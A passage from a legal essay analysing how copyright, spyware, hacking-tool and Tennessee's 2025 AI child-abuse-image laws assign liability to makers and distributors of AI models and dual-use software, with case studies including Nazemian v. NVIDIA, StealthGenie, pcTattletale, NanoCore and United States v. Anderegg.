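The decision quickly affected lawsuits over chatbots. News publishers had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of contributing to infringement by ChatGPT users, and a New York judge let those claims proceed in 2025 (Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025)). After *Cox*, the publishers gave up the claims that relied on material contribution. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed them permanently in August and did not let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories against Microsoft. Because the publishers had conceded, the judge did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. The dismissal did not affect the publishers' claims that OpenAI itself copied their articles.

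Film studios have had more success using advertisements as evidence. MiniMax, a Chinese company, promoted its Hailuo video generator as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", with images of the studios' superheroes, and paid Instagram users to do the same. A federal judge found this enough to allege inducement (Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026)). Disney and Warner Bros. are also suing the image generator Midjourney, which asked for judgment under *Cox* in July. The studios replied that their complaints contain plenty of evidence of intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). No ruling appears to have been published.

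One early decision seems hard to reconcile with *Cox*. Less than a week after the Supreme Court ruled, a California judge let a photographer's claims proceed against Twitter, which he said had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But the *Cox* majority had said that failing to prevent infringement is not enough for liability. If other judges follow the footnote, a company that hosts models would be safer with even a weak enforcement policy than with none.

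### Judging the whole product or the part

*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* is the most important case for fine-tuned models. Several authors allege that NVIDIA gave its customers scripts, or small programs, that automatically download and prepare The Pile, a collection of training data. According to the complaint, The Pile includes about 196,640 books. The scripts came with the NeMo Megatron Framework, a large toolkit for building language models.

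In its brief on *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the court should consider the whole toolkit, which customers can use to train models on licensed text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. The company said that the download function was optional, that customers had to modify a script to use it, and that the authors had not identified anyone who had done so. It warned that suppliers of any general-purpose software could otherwise be liable for what their customers did.

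Judge Jon Tigar rejected this argument in May 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that he looked at the specific scripts, which the authors alleged had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also found that the authors had adequately alleged inducement, even without advertising, because NVIDIA had written and distributed code for obtaining the books.

At this early stage the judge had to accept the authors' allegations as true, so NVIDIA may still win. The books were only one part of The Pile, and the company could try to show that customers had lawful reasons to download the rest. The inducement ruling is also open to challenge. *Grokster* required evidence of intent beyond the product itself, but if supplying a tool counts as encouraging its use, inducement and tailoring become almost the same thing.

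Patent cases support Tigar's approach to tailoring. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a company can't escape liability by putting an infringing component inside a larger product that has lawful uses. A year later, in *Lucent v. Gateway*, the same court looked at Microsoft Outlook's date-picking tool rather than the whole program. Since the *Cox* majority said its two routes match patent law, these cases are a natural guide to what "tailored" means.

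### Applying *Cox* to the example models

*Cox* concerns civil liability for copyright infringement. It does not bind a criminal court applying another statute, and its reasoning depends on the Copyright Act not addressing suppliers, whereas laws on drug pipes and car-theft devices specify which suppliers are guilty. Even American trademark law has a different rule. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. The *Cox* majority did not mention *Inwood*.

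A legislature could still use the two routes to liability for other harms. For example, it could make people liable for supplying an AI model only if they induced a crime or the model was "tailored" to crime.

The unmodified base model would be lawful. It has many legitimate uses, and its developer's ban on criminal use resembles the warnings Cox sent to subscribers. Learning that someone had made a harmful derivative would not make the developer liable. Weak safeguards alone would not either, although they could add to other evidence of intent, as the missing filters did in *Grokster*.

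The security-testing model would also pass, whether a court examined the whole model or only the fine-tuning, because honest testers use the skills that the fine-tuning added. The report about thieves gave the model's maker knowledge of the misuse but did not show that the maker encouraged it. Sotomayor's approach would probably lead to the same result, because the maker did not know who the thieves were.

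The result for the refusal-stripped chatbot would depend more on how its maker promoted it. Novelists and security researchers have lawful reasons to want the refusals removed, so even the alteration alone is capable of substantial lawful use. This would remain true if most users were fraudsters, although that could be enough for a conviction under a test modelled on the drug paraphernalia law. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence of inducement, such as a post offering the chatbot to members of a fraud forum who had just lost access to a similar service. Grokster similarly pursued Napster's former users.

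The abuse-image adapter is tailored to crime. It is a separate file, like NVIDIA's scripts, and has no known lawful use. If its maker merged it into the base model, the base model's lawful uses would not excuse the harmful part under the approach in *Ricoh*.

A court that judges parts separately must also decide how small a part can be. A prosecutor could pick out the few training examples that taught the security-testing model to exploit one flaw, and argue that this part was tailored to break-ins. NVIDIA's scripts were separate programs, so the judge could easily see where each part began and ended, but a model's weights have no such divisions. The most defensible unit is probably the whole change made in one round of fine-tuning, because that is what the maker chose to add.

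## Hacking tools and spyware: when a dual-use label fails

A program that lets an office technician repair a colleague's computer from home can also let a thief read a stranger's email. Under *Cox*, the supplier of a program with substantial lawful uses isn't liable for customers' copyright infringement unless it encouraged the infringement. Criminal laws on spyware and hacking tools use other tests, which vary widely. Liability depends on a device's design under an American statute and on a program's purpose under German law. An international treaty requires both a criminal design and a criminal intention. In Britain, a supplier's belief about what buyers will probably do can be enough for liability.

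### Section 2512 and the homemade amplifier

Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code prohibits making, possessing, selling or shipping a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The defendant must know this about the design or have "reason to know" it, so a seller who ignored obvious facts can be guilty. This is stricter than the drug paraphernalia law, which requires that a seller actually know what customers are likely to do with the product.

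When Congress passed the statute in 1968, it had in mind devices such as a radio transmitter disguised as a martini olive, a microphone hidden in a fountain pen, and the "spike mike", which picks up sound through a wall. A Senate report explained that the spike or the disguise made secret listening the main use of these devices. A device could be banned even if it had some innocent uses, but not merely because it was small or could be adapted for eavesdropping. *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, says Congress did not mean to ban the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events.

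Judge Roney's opinion in *United States v. Schweihs* (1978) shows how narrow this test is. One night in 1975, the owner of a Florida car repair shop found John Schweihs hiding under a car next to an office of the security company Wells Fargo. Nearby were an open telephone junction box, a voltmeter attached to its wires, a scanner tuned to the police frequency and a homemade amplifier. Prosecutors argued that Schweihs was using the equipment to learn whether a burglary had set off a silent alarm. A jury convicted him of possessing an interception device.

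The Fifth Circuit reversed the conviction. It accepted that Schweihs might have built the amplifier for secret interception and was using it that way, but held that only the device's design matters under § 2512. Both government experts had admitted that the device was basically an ordinary amplifier, which would also work with a radio or a record player. The government pointed to an input capacitor that helped the amplifier tap a line without detection, but the court replied that many ordinary amplifiers contain one.

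Under this approach, the maker's purpose matters less than it does in most design tests. A speech-recognition model fine-tuned to pick out passwords from tapped calls might still be mainly useful for transcribing meetings, in which case § 2512 would not cover it. The training data would help the prosecution only by showing what the model was good at.

The same section separately makes it a crime to advertise any device in a way that promotes its use for secret interception, even if the device is an ordinary tape recorder. The Justice Department's manual, citing the 1974 decision *United States v. Bast*, says this applies even when the advertised recording would be lawful, as when one person in a conversation secretly records it. The manual also says that "device" includes a set of parts that a buyer can readily assemble, so a seller can't escape the ban by shipping a bugging kit in pieces.

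Section 2512 exempts communications companies and government bodies, along with their employees and contractors, when doing their normal work. It has no exemption for parents, employers or private security testers. They can be convicted of making or selling monitoring software only if prosecutors prove that its design makes it primarily useful for secret interception.

### The Budapest Convention

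The main international treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe reprints in *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Article 6 covers programs and other devices "designed or adapted primarily" for any of four offences: breaking into a computer system, intercepting private data, damaging data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. Countries that join must pass laws to punish people who make, sell, import, distribute or possess such a tool, or obtain it for use, if they intend someone to use it for one of those offences.

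The prosecution therefore has to prove that the tool was designed primarily for crime and that the defendant intended it to be used for crime. Schweihs would also have escaped liability under this test, because his amplifier was not designed primarily for crime. A researcher who collects real viruses to study them would escape liability because the researcher does not intend anyone to attack a computer with them. The article also excludes liability for people whose purpose is lawful, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

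Countries can opt out of most of article 6, but they must still punish people who sell or distribute stolen passwords and access codes. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it declined to apply the article to tools designed primarily for damaging data or disrupting systems. American prosecutors have therefore often had to charge the sellers of such tools with helping their customers commit crimes.

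### Britain's section 3A

Britain went further than the treaty requires. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, applies to any "article", including any program or data held in electronic form. The article does not have to be designed for crime. The section creates several offences:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an article, intending someone to use it to commit or assist a computer misuse offence;
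- supplying or offering to supply an article, believing that it is likely to be used in that way;
- obtaining an article in order to use it for such an offence, or to supply it for that use.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The second offence is the unusual one, because believing that misuse is likely is enough to make a supplier guilty, even one who hopes that nobody misuses the tool. It does not apply to someone who makes a tool and keeps it, or to a supplier who honestly but foolishly believes that all the customers are professionals.

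The Act does not define "likely" or expressly exempt authorised testing. A tester who has the owner's permission does not commit a computer misuse offence, so someone who supplies a tool only to such testers does not risk liability, but someone who publishes it for everyone can't be as sure of that.

### Germany's section 202c and the 2009 decision

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code took effect in August 2007. It punishes a person who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a computer program "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. Other sections apply the same rule to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The maximum sentence was originally one year and is now two. The text does not mention security testing. Critics pointed out that a program has no purpose of its own, and that security testers and data thieves use the same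 programs.

Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court: the manager of a company that tested clients' security, a professor who gave students a tool for scanning networks, and a private computer user. In May 2009 the court refused to admit their complaints. It reasoned that none of them faced a real risk of prosecution if courts interpreted section 202c correctly, and it explained the correct interpretation.

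The court held that the section covers a program only if its developer created or altered it intending people to use it for one of the listed offences, and only if there was objective evidence of that intention. The evidence could be the form of the program itself, or distribution and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, was not enough, because Parliament had written "purpose" rather than "suitable". Dual-use tools were therefore outside the section.

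The company manager had a harder case because his testers also used malicious programs collected from hackers. Such a program could meet the definition. But section 202c also requires that the person be preparing an offence, and a tester whose client has agreed to the attack is not preparing one. The court cited article 6 of the Budapest Convention to support this reading.

Because the court refused to admit the complaints, its reasoning does not formally bind other German courts, but it remains the leading interpretation. The court combined two kinds of evidence that American law keeps more separate. The test in *Posters 'N' Things* is what customers will probably do with the product, whatever the maker wanted. The German court starts from what the developer wanted, but requires that intent to show in the product or its sale.

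The four rules would treat the same tool quite differently:

| Rule | What the tool must be | What the person must know or intend | Authorised testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 2512 (United States) | Primarily useful for secret interception because of its design; or any device advertised for that use | Knowledge of the design or the advertisement's content; for the design, reason to know is enough | No general exception |
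| Article 6 (Budapest Convention) | Designed or adapted primarily for a computer offence | Intention that someone use it for an offence | Expressly excluded |
| Section 3A (Britain) | Any article, program or data | Intention; for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | No express exception, but authorised use is not an offence |
| Section 202c (Germany) | A program whose purpose, shown objectively, is a computer offence | Preparation of an offence | Excluded by the court's interpretation |

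### StealthGenie and pcTattletale

Sellers of spyware can describe their products as tools for families and businesses, because parents may have good reasons to monitor a young child's phone and employers can often monitor the computers they own. Two American prosecutions under § 2512 show why that description may not help the sellers.

StealthGenie was a phone app that recorded calls, copied messages and could switch on a phone's microphone to pick up conversations within 15 feet. A buyer needed only a few minutes with the phone to install it, and most owners of monitored phones could not detect it. Hammad Akbar, of Lahore, Pakistan, ran the company that sold it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*, the company wrote in its business plan that its target customers were people who suspected a spouse or partner of cheating.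 The website's testimonials were aimed at similar buyers, and prosecutors alleged that Akbar and his associates had made them up.

StealthGenie's business plan made it hard to claim that the app was for parental monitoring, and the app's features were also strong evidence against that claim. Parents can tell a child that a phone is monitored, and companies can tell their staff, so hiding the app matters much more to someone spying on an adult who would object. By contrast, Schweihs's amplifier was no better suited to secret listening than to playing records.

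The FBI arrested Akbar in Los Angeles in September 2014, and he pleaded guilty that November. He had to pay a $500,000 fine and hand over the app's source code, VOA reported. The judge sentenced him to the ten days he had already spent in jail. Akbar told the court that he would not have sold the app if he had known it was illegal, according to The American Bazaar. In a separate civil case, the same judge permanently banned sales of the app, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently*.

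The next conviction of a spyware seller came more than eleven years later. Bryan Fleming ran pcTattletale from Michigan, selling software that secretly recorded video of everything that happened on a phone or computer and let the buyer watch from elsewhere. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* describes the evidence in the investigators' request for a search warrant. The website carried a warning against unlawful use, but it also advertised that the product had helped thousands of "spouses", families and employers. In a YouTube video, Fleming explained how to monitor a spouse's phone and said the spouse would not be able to see the app.

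An undercover federal agent then posed as a marketer who wanted to promote the software for a commission. Fleming sent him four banners, one of which called it the "#1 catch a cheater spy app", and remarked that more women wanted to catch their man than the other way around. The agent next posed as a woman who wanted to install the software on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. Investigators also found an older email from a customer who feared her boyfriend would notice the charge on his credit card. Fleming replied that the charge could appear as a "generic computer scan".

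This last email is especially damaging because Fleming was helping a particular customer hide the software from a particular man. Advertisements, by contrast, are aimed at strangers, and a seller can say they were exaggerated or written by someone else. Fleming's warning against unlawful use failed for much the same reason as the tobacco labels on drug pipes: his other dealings with customers contradicted it.

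Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026 to one count under § 2512. In April a federal judge in San Diego fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already spent in custody, as Smalley reported in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. He also received supervised release, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. The sentencing guidelines had suggested up to six months in prison. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* notes that no victim submitted a statement about the harm, which may have influenced the judge.

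Fleming's lawyer said that Fleming had not known the software was illegal until his arrest in December 2022. That would not be a defence, because § 2512 requires knowledge of what the device is for, not knowledge of the law. It also does not explain why he stayed in business until 2024, when he closed pcTattletale after a hacker exposed the records of more than 138,000 customers.

Both men pleaded guilty, so neither case produced a ruling on whether software alone is a "device". A civil case, *Luis v. Zang* (2016), came closer. Joseph Zang had secretly installed WebWatcher, a monitoring program, on his wife's computer, and a man who had been writing to her sued the program's maker. Judge Gilman and one colleague on the Sixth Circuit let the suit continue, with a third judge dissenting. According to Inside Privacy's *Sixth Circuit Allows Lawsuit to Proceed Against Electronic Monitoring Software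 Company*, the court allowed a claim under § 2512 and a claim that the company was directly liable because of its continuing role after the sale. The judges assumed that the complaint was true, so they did not decide what WebWatcher was primarily useful for.

### NanoCore and the choice of forum

Programs that control a computer remotely are more plausibly dual-use than spyware is. Technical support staff use commercial ones such as TeamViewer every day, and selling them is lawful in the United States, as Krebs on Security (2018) points out. Criminals use similar programs, which investigators call remote access trojans, to steal files and spy through webcams.

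Taylor Huddleston, a young programmer in Arkansas, wrote a remote-access tool called NanoCore and sold it on Hackforums, a site popular with inexperienced hackers. He also ran Net Seal, a licensing service that collected payments for other programmers' software and stopped buyers from copying it. When the FBI arrested him, he said that NanoCore was a harmless tool for administrators. He had some evidence of good faith, since he had scolded customers who boasted of illegal use and cancelled their licences. He also complained of a double standard, because criminals had misused TeamViewer for years and nobody had raided its offices.

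Krebs on Security (2017), a news site about computer crime, found that defence weak. Allison Nixon, a researcher who had spent years studying Hackforums, said that someone who sold such a tool there while scolding buyers for spying could at best be the most naive developer on Earth. She also rejected the comparison with TeamViewer, saying that it was extremely dangerous to run a remote-access program from Hackforums on one's own computer because sellers there had been known to take over their customers' machines. The developer of Blackshades, a rival program, had built in a hidden way to do so. Huddleston's power to cancel licences also protected his income by stopping people from using the software without paying.

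Prosecutors relied even more on Huddleston's dealings with Zachary Shames, a college student who sold a program that records everything a victim types. Shames used Net Seal to distribute it and paid Huddleston at least a thousand times. More than 3,000 people bought Shames's program and used it on over 16,000 computers. Prosecutors also cited private chat logs as evidence that Huddleston meant NanoCore to be used without computer owners' consent.

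Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended criminal use, so there was no trial. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had predicted that the government would have trouble winning one. In February 2018 Huddleston received 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018). That release states that criminals used NanoCore to infect or try to infect tens of thousands of computers. The local prosecutors' announcement, *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), puts the number above 100,000.

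Huddleston received a far longer sentence than the spyware sellers, although prosecutors had to prove more about his state of mind. Under Section 2512, they would have had to show only that NanoCore's design made it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications and that he had reason to know this. To prove aiding and abetting, they needed evidence that he wanted his customers' crimes to succeed.

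Other sellers used the same forum and a similar defence. Colton Grubbs sold a program called LuminosityLink to more than 8,600 customers, mainly through Hackforums, and received 30 months in prison in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court To Selling “Blackshades” Malware* (2014) reports that Brendan Johnston, a Blackshades administrator, sold the program and helped customers with technical problems. Technical support is useful evidence because customers who ask for help often describe what they are doing.

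The choice of forum is weaker evidence than it may seem, because honest security researchers also read hacker forums and sometimes post there. A reader of the Krebs article objected that nobody should go to prison for advertising on the wrong website. In each of these cases, though, prosecutors also had evidence from messages, payments or customer support that linked the seller to particular crimes. All the defendants pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether a sale on Hackforums would have been enough by itself. Sellers of criminal chatbots advertise on similar forums, so that question may yet arise for AI models.

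### Whether these laws discourage lawful testing

Security researchers have long objected that laws against hacking tools frighten the people who make computers safer, since a program that can't break into a system is no use for testing it. Metasploit, a collection of attack programs, is a standard tool for testers and is also popular with criminals. Publishing such tools openly lets small companies and students test their own systems, but the developer then can't choose who uses them.

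Some researchers did change their behaviour. In 2007 the developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it in Germany because of section 202c and arranged for it to continue in the Netherlands. The editor of the German computer magazine *iX* reported himself to prosecutors for publishing a disc of security tools, hoping to force a decision, but they declined to charge him.

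These laws leave room for testing, which is the most direct answer to the objection. The Budapest Convention expressly protects it, the German court's reading excludes dual-use tools from the offence, and a British tester with permission commits no offence. Parliament also included a defence for testing image models in its 2026 law on abuse-image generators. But such exceptions protect people with permission better than people who publish tools, because an author who posts a program online has no contract with the strangers who download it.

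Prosecutors' guidance fills part of this gap in England and Wales. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes there, tells its lawyers to consider whether the developer made an article deliberately and solely for computer crime, whether companies sell it through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. They should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, for example by sending it to a vetted list of security professionals instead of posting it openly. These factors make a case against anyone who develops a standard testing tool very unlikely. However, the guidance can change without a vote in Parliament and does not alter what the offence covers, so a careful lawyer would still have to tell a client that publishing a tool one expects criminals to use may be a crime.

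The charges brought so far are also reassuring. The people convicted in the cases above sold to jealous partners or to hackers. In Britain, Goncalo Esteves was sentenced to two years in prison in 2018 after running a website where malware writers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their software. Rumold did not think prosecutors in the Huddleston case were claiming that selling a remote access tool is illegal, and said the EFF would be very interested in a case where they did. Prosecutors have not even pursued most companies that sell spyware openly. Eva Galperin, also of the EFF, told The Record that she could count on one hand the companies that had faced consequences.

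Even so, a short list of prosecutions can't show how many tools developers never published. Someone who abandons a project for fear of the law leaves no court record, and the KisMAC case is known only because its developer announced the reason. The evidence suggests that these laws rarely punish honest testers, but it does not show how often they deter them. Clear wording would deter fewer of them, and the German court's interpretation is better than section 3A in this respect.

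### Applying the tests to the security-testing model

The maker of the security-testing model trained it for authorised testers and described it that way, but left it online after reading a security company's report that thieves were using it.

Section 2512 would not cover the model, because its main use is finding weaknesses in computer systems, not intercepting communications, and its maker does not advertise it for secret listening. Even if a court treated a file of weights as a "device", *Schweihs* would protect a person who downloaded the model and used it to tap a network from this charge, though other laws punish the tapping itself.

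The model would fall outside article 6 for two reasons. Its maker did not design or adapt it primarily for an offence, and did not intend anyone to commit one. The maker knew about the thieves from reading about them, but article 6 requires intention, not just knowledge. A prosecutor might argue that leaving the model online showed that the maker had come to intend an offence, but a more natural explanation is that the maker thought it did more good than harm.

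The German result is similar, because the model's training and description show that its purpose is authorised testing, and a stranger's misuse does not change that. The weights also may not count as a "computer program", since they are numbers that another program has to load, but the maker would probably not need this argument.

Section 3A is much more dangerous for the maker. Weights are "data held in electronic form", so they are clearly an article, even if the maker designed them for lawful use. A prosecutor would say the maker was offering the model to the public while believing that someone was likely to use it for a break-in. The maker must hold this belief at the time of the supply or offer. Downloads before the maker read the report would not count unless the maker already expected misuse, but each day the model stays online afterwards is arguably a new offer.

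The maker's best answer depends on whether the "it" that is "likely to be used" means the model in general or one person's copy. The maker is at risk of conviction on the first reading but has a good defence on the second. The same would be true under the offence for car-theft devices if Parliament extended it to software. The text of section 3A allows either reading.

Prosecutors would probably not charge this maker, because the model was built for security firms and they use it widely. The guidance would also encourage the maker to move the model behind a registration page and check who the users are. Doing so would not recover the copies already downloaded, but it would be good evidence of what the maker believed about later users.

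The "authorised testers only" label would barely protect the maker if it posted the model on Hackforums with a list of companies the model had already broken into, or answered a customer who wanted help getting past a named hospital's security and had no contract with the hospital. The model's weights would be the same, but the maker would probably be guilty under section 3A and, in the United States, might be guilty of aiding a break-in. In Germany, the forum post could also be the objective sign of criminal purpose that the Constitutional Court required, although the maker could reply that it developed the model for testers before anyone wrote the post.

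If a stranger copied the model and advertised it to thieves, the German test might not treat the unaltered testing model as a criminal one, because the test concerns the purpose for which a developer created or altered a program. Section 3A judges each supplier by that supplier's own intention or belief, so a court could convict the stranger without convicting the original maker. For eavesdropping devices, § 2512 allows the same result by making the advertisement a separate crime.

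## Tennessee's 2025 law on software for making child abuse images

Unlike the laws on hacking tools and spyware, Tennessee's 2025 law was written with AI models in mind. It applies the method of the drug paraphernalia laws to software that makes child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The House approved it 94 to 0, and it became Public Chapter 257 on 29 April, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 769* (2025). It took effect on 1 July.

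### The offence and its three grades

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 769* (2025) covers "technology, software, or digital tools designed for the purpose of creating" material that shows a minor in sexual activity, or in simulated sexual activity that is patently offensive. LegiList's *SB 741* (2025), a summary of the enacted version, describes the same offence. Knowingly possessing such a tool is a Class E felony, the lowest of Tennessee's five felony classes. Distributing one is a Class C felony, and producing one is a Class B felony, the second highest. Fine-tuning a model presumably counts as producing a tool, so a person who trains an adapter would face a much more serious charge than someone who downloads it.

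Tennessee already punished people for the images, including those made with AI. Possessing them is a Class B, C or D felony depending on the number, so holding the tool is a lesser crime than holding a single image. The Tennessee General Assembly Fiscal Review Committee's *SB 741* (2025) predicted no significant change in the number of prosecutions, because it assumed prosecutors could already charge the same people under the image offences. That seems doubtful for someone who has the software but no images. The existing production offence also concerns people who involve a minor in making the material, and someone who trains a model on old photographs arguably does not do that.

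No prosecution under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026, so no court has said what its terms mean.

### The seven factors

A court deciding what a tool was designed for must consider seven factors and anything else that is logically relevant. Five closely follow the federal paraphernalia list. The other two resemble factors in the Model Drug Paraphernalia Act that Congress left out of it.

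| Tennessee factor | Paraphernalia counterpart | What it could mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's statements about the tool's use | Model Act only | Forum posts, private messages, notes on the training |
| Illegal material in the defendant's possession | Model Act only: drug residue, closeness to drugs | Training photographs, or images the model produced |
| Instructions supplied with the tool | Both lists | A guide to settings and prompts |
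| Descriptive materials | Both lists | The model card, name, tags and sample images |
| How the tool was advertised or offered when the defendant obtained it | Both lists, as separate factors for advertising and display | The forum or web page it came from |
| Legitimate uses in the community | Both lists | Art, advertising, research on detecting abuse images |
| Expert testimony | Both lists | Tests of the output with and without the fine-tuning |

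Tennessee dropped the two remaining federal factors, which are whether the seller is a legitimate supplier and what share of the seller's sales the item makes up. Neither would reveal much about a model that people download for free.

The advertising factor fits people who download a tool better than people who make one. It concerns how someone offered the tool to the defendant, and a person who trained an adapter did not obtain it from anyone. A maker's own advertisements would still count as statements or descriptive materials.

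WomensLaw's *39-17-1002. Definitions* reproduces the definitions for this part of the state's code, which define "community" as the judicial district where the alleged crime took place. A court might therefore have to ask what people in and around one Tennessee city do with a model that millions use worldwide. This makes little difference for a popular image generator, which has lawful users everywhere, but a specialised research model might have no users in the district except the defendant. The definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", so a judge can give the word another meaning if the context requires it.

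### Whether the test is design or intent

Under the Act, the factors determine what a tool was "designed for". But Tennessee Courts' *Juvenile Legislative Update 2025* (2025) says they determine whether tools "are used or possessed with intent" to create the material. The bill's official caption has the same wording. A caption can't change the text of a statute, but the factors add to the confusion because some are about the tool and others are about the person who has it.

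Suppose two neighbours download the same ordinary image generator. One makes greeting cards. The other has a collection of abuse images and tells a friend that he plans to make more. The first two factors count heavily against the second man, but he has the same tool as his neighbour, and its developer did not design it for making abuse images. He is guilty of possessing the images in either case, but he is guilty under this Act only if the test is his own intent rather than the tool's design.

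A police analyst who studies the abuse-image adapter knows that its maker designed it for abuse, so she fits the wording of the possession offence even though she has no criminal purpose. Britain's 2026 law exempts people who test models, but the Act has no exemption for them, or for police or researchers.

Decisions on drug pipes support both readings. In *Posters 'N' Things*, the Supreme Court adopted an objective test partly because Congress had omitted the Model Act's factors on the owner's statements and intent. Tennessee restored the factor on statements, which suggests that its legislature did care about the individual. But in *Hoffman Estates*, the Court read "designed for use" as referring to the manufacturer's design, and Tennessee used only "designed", without the federal law's alternative of "primarily intended". Neither case binds Tennessee's courts in interpreting a state statute.

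The most sensible reading of the Act applies the first two factors differently to makers and downloaders. A maker's messages and training photographs are direct evidence of what the maker designed. A downloader's messages and image collection show only what the downloader knew and wanted, so they should count towards the knowledge requirement. Under this reading, "designed" would remain a fact about the tool, and having ordinary software would not become a felony because of who has it.

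### What the First Amendment allows states to ban

The Act must also satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court's decisions concern images rather than the software that makes them, and they distinguish sharply between images of real children and images of imaginary ones.

The Constitution doesn't protect obscene material. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish a person merely for having obscene material at home.

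The rule is stricter for images of real children. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban the sale of such images even if they are not obscene, because making them involves abuse and circulating them prolongs the harm to the child. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states that want to destroy the market for these images to ban possession at home too.

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to images that only appear to show minors, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because no child is abused in making such images and the ban was not limited to obscenity. The Court rejected the government's arguments that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encourage abuse, that they help sustain the market for real ones, and that they make it harder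 to prove that a real image is real. On the market argument, it reasoned that few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer-made substitutes sold equally well. It did not rule on "morphed" images, in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child, but noted that these affect real children's interests.

Congress responded in 2003 with 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which applies even if the child depicted does not exist. The provisions at issue in the Anderegg case cover only obscene images.

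### *United States v. Anderegg*

According to the prosecution's account, as set out by Judge Lee (2026) in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Anderegg, a software engineer, installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that enabled it to depict genitals. Prosecutors said he then made hundreds of realistic images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They conceded that the images did not show any actual child.

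On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the computer and software had crossed state lines, and that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. The court disagreed, in the opinion reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed. The Supreme Court had rejected the government's other arguments in 2002.

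*Free Speech Coalition* would still allow a ban if the government showed a much stronger and more direct link between virtual images and child abuse. The Seventh Circuit found that prosecutors had only repeated their old claims, and its own review of the research was inconclusive.

Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing obscene images and of sending them to a minor. Two of the three judges also asked the Supreme Court for guidance because AI images are now almost impossible to tell from photographs. They quoted Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in 2002 that if technology made it impossible to prosecute people for real images, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also thinks the case shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify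 the law. The Court does not appear to have agreed to hear the case. For now the decision binds federal courts in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, but not courts in Tennessee.

### Whether Tennessee can ban the tools

Tennessee's Act does not require that the images be obscene. Its phrase "patently offensive" reflects only one of the three parts of the *Miller* test for obscenity and applies only to simulated activity. The Act therefore covers some tools for making images that *Free Speech Coalition* protects, such as scenes with imaginary minors in a serious film about abuse.

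The state could reply that it is regulating what software does, as the DMCA did in the DeCSS case. That argument is weaker here because the Act is content-based, since it defines the forbidden function by what the images show. A Tennessee court could avoid much of the difficulty by reading the Act to cover only tools for making obscene images or images of real children.

I think *Stanley* probably does not protect someone from the possession offence if they keep a tool at home to make obscene virtual images for private use.

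The Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to people who import obscene films for their own use, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. If a state can punish someone for making an image, it can probably also punish that person for possessing equipment designed to make it, though no court seems to have decided this.

A tool trained on photographs of real victims is easier to ban. The child-protection group PACT objects in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) that AI images are not made "in a vacuum", because models learn from existing pictures. The objection is weak against Stable Diffusion in general, since learning from ordinary pictures abuses nobody. It is much more persuasive when the pictures are records of abuse. Training then makes new use of those records, and demand for training data could give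 people a reason to collect more, which is the kind of harm that concerned the Court in *Ferber* and *Osborne*.

### What other states have done

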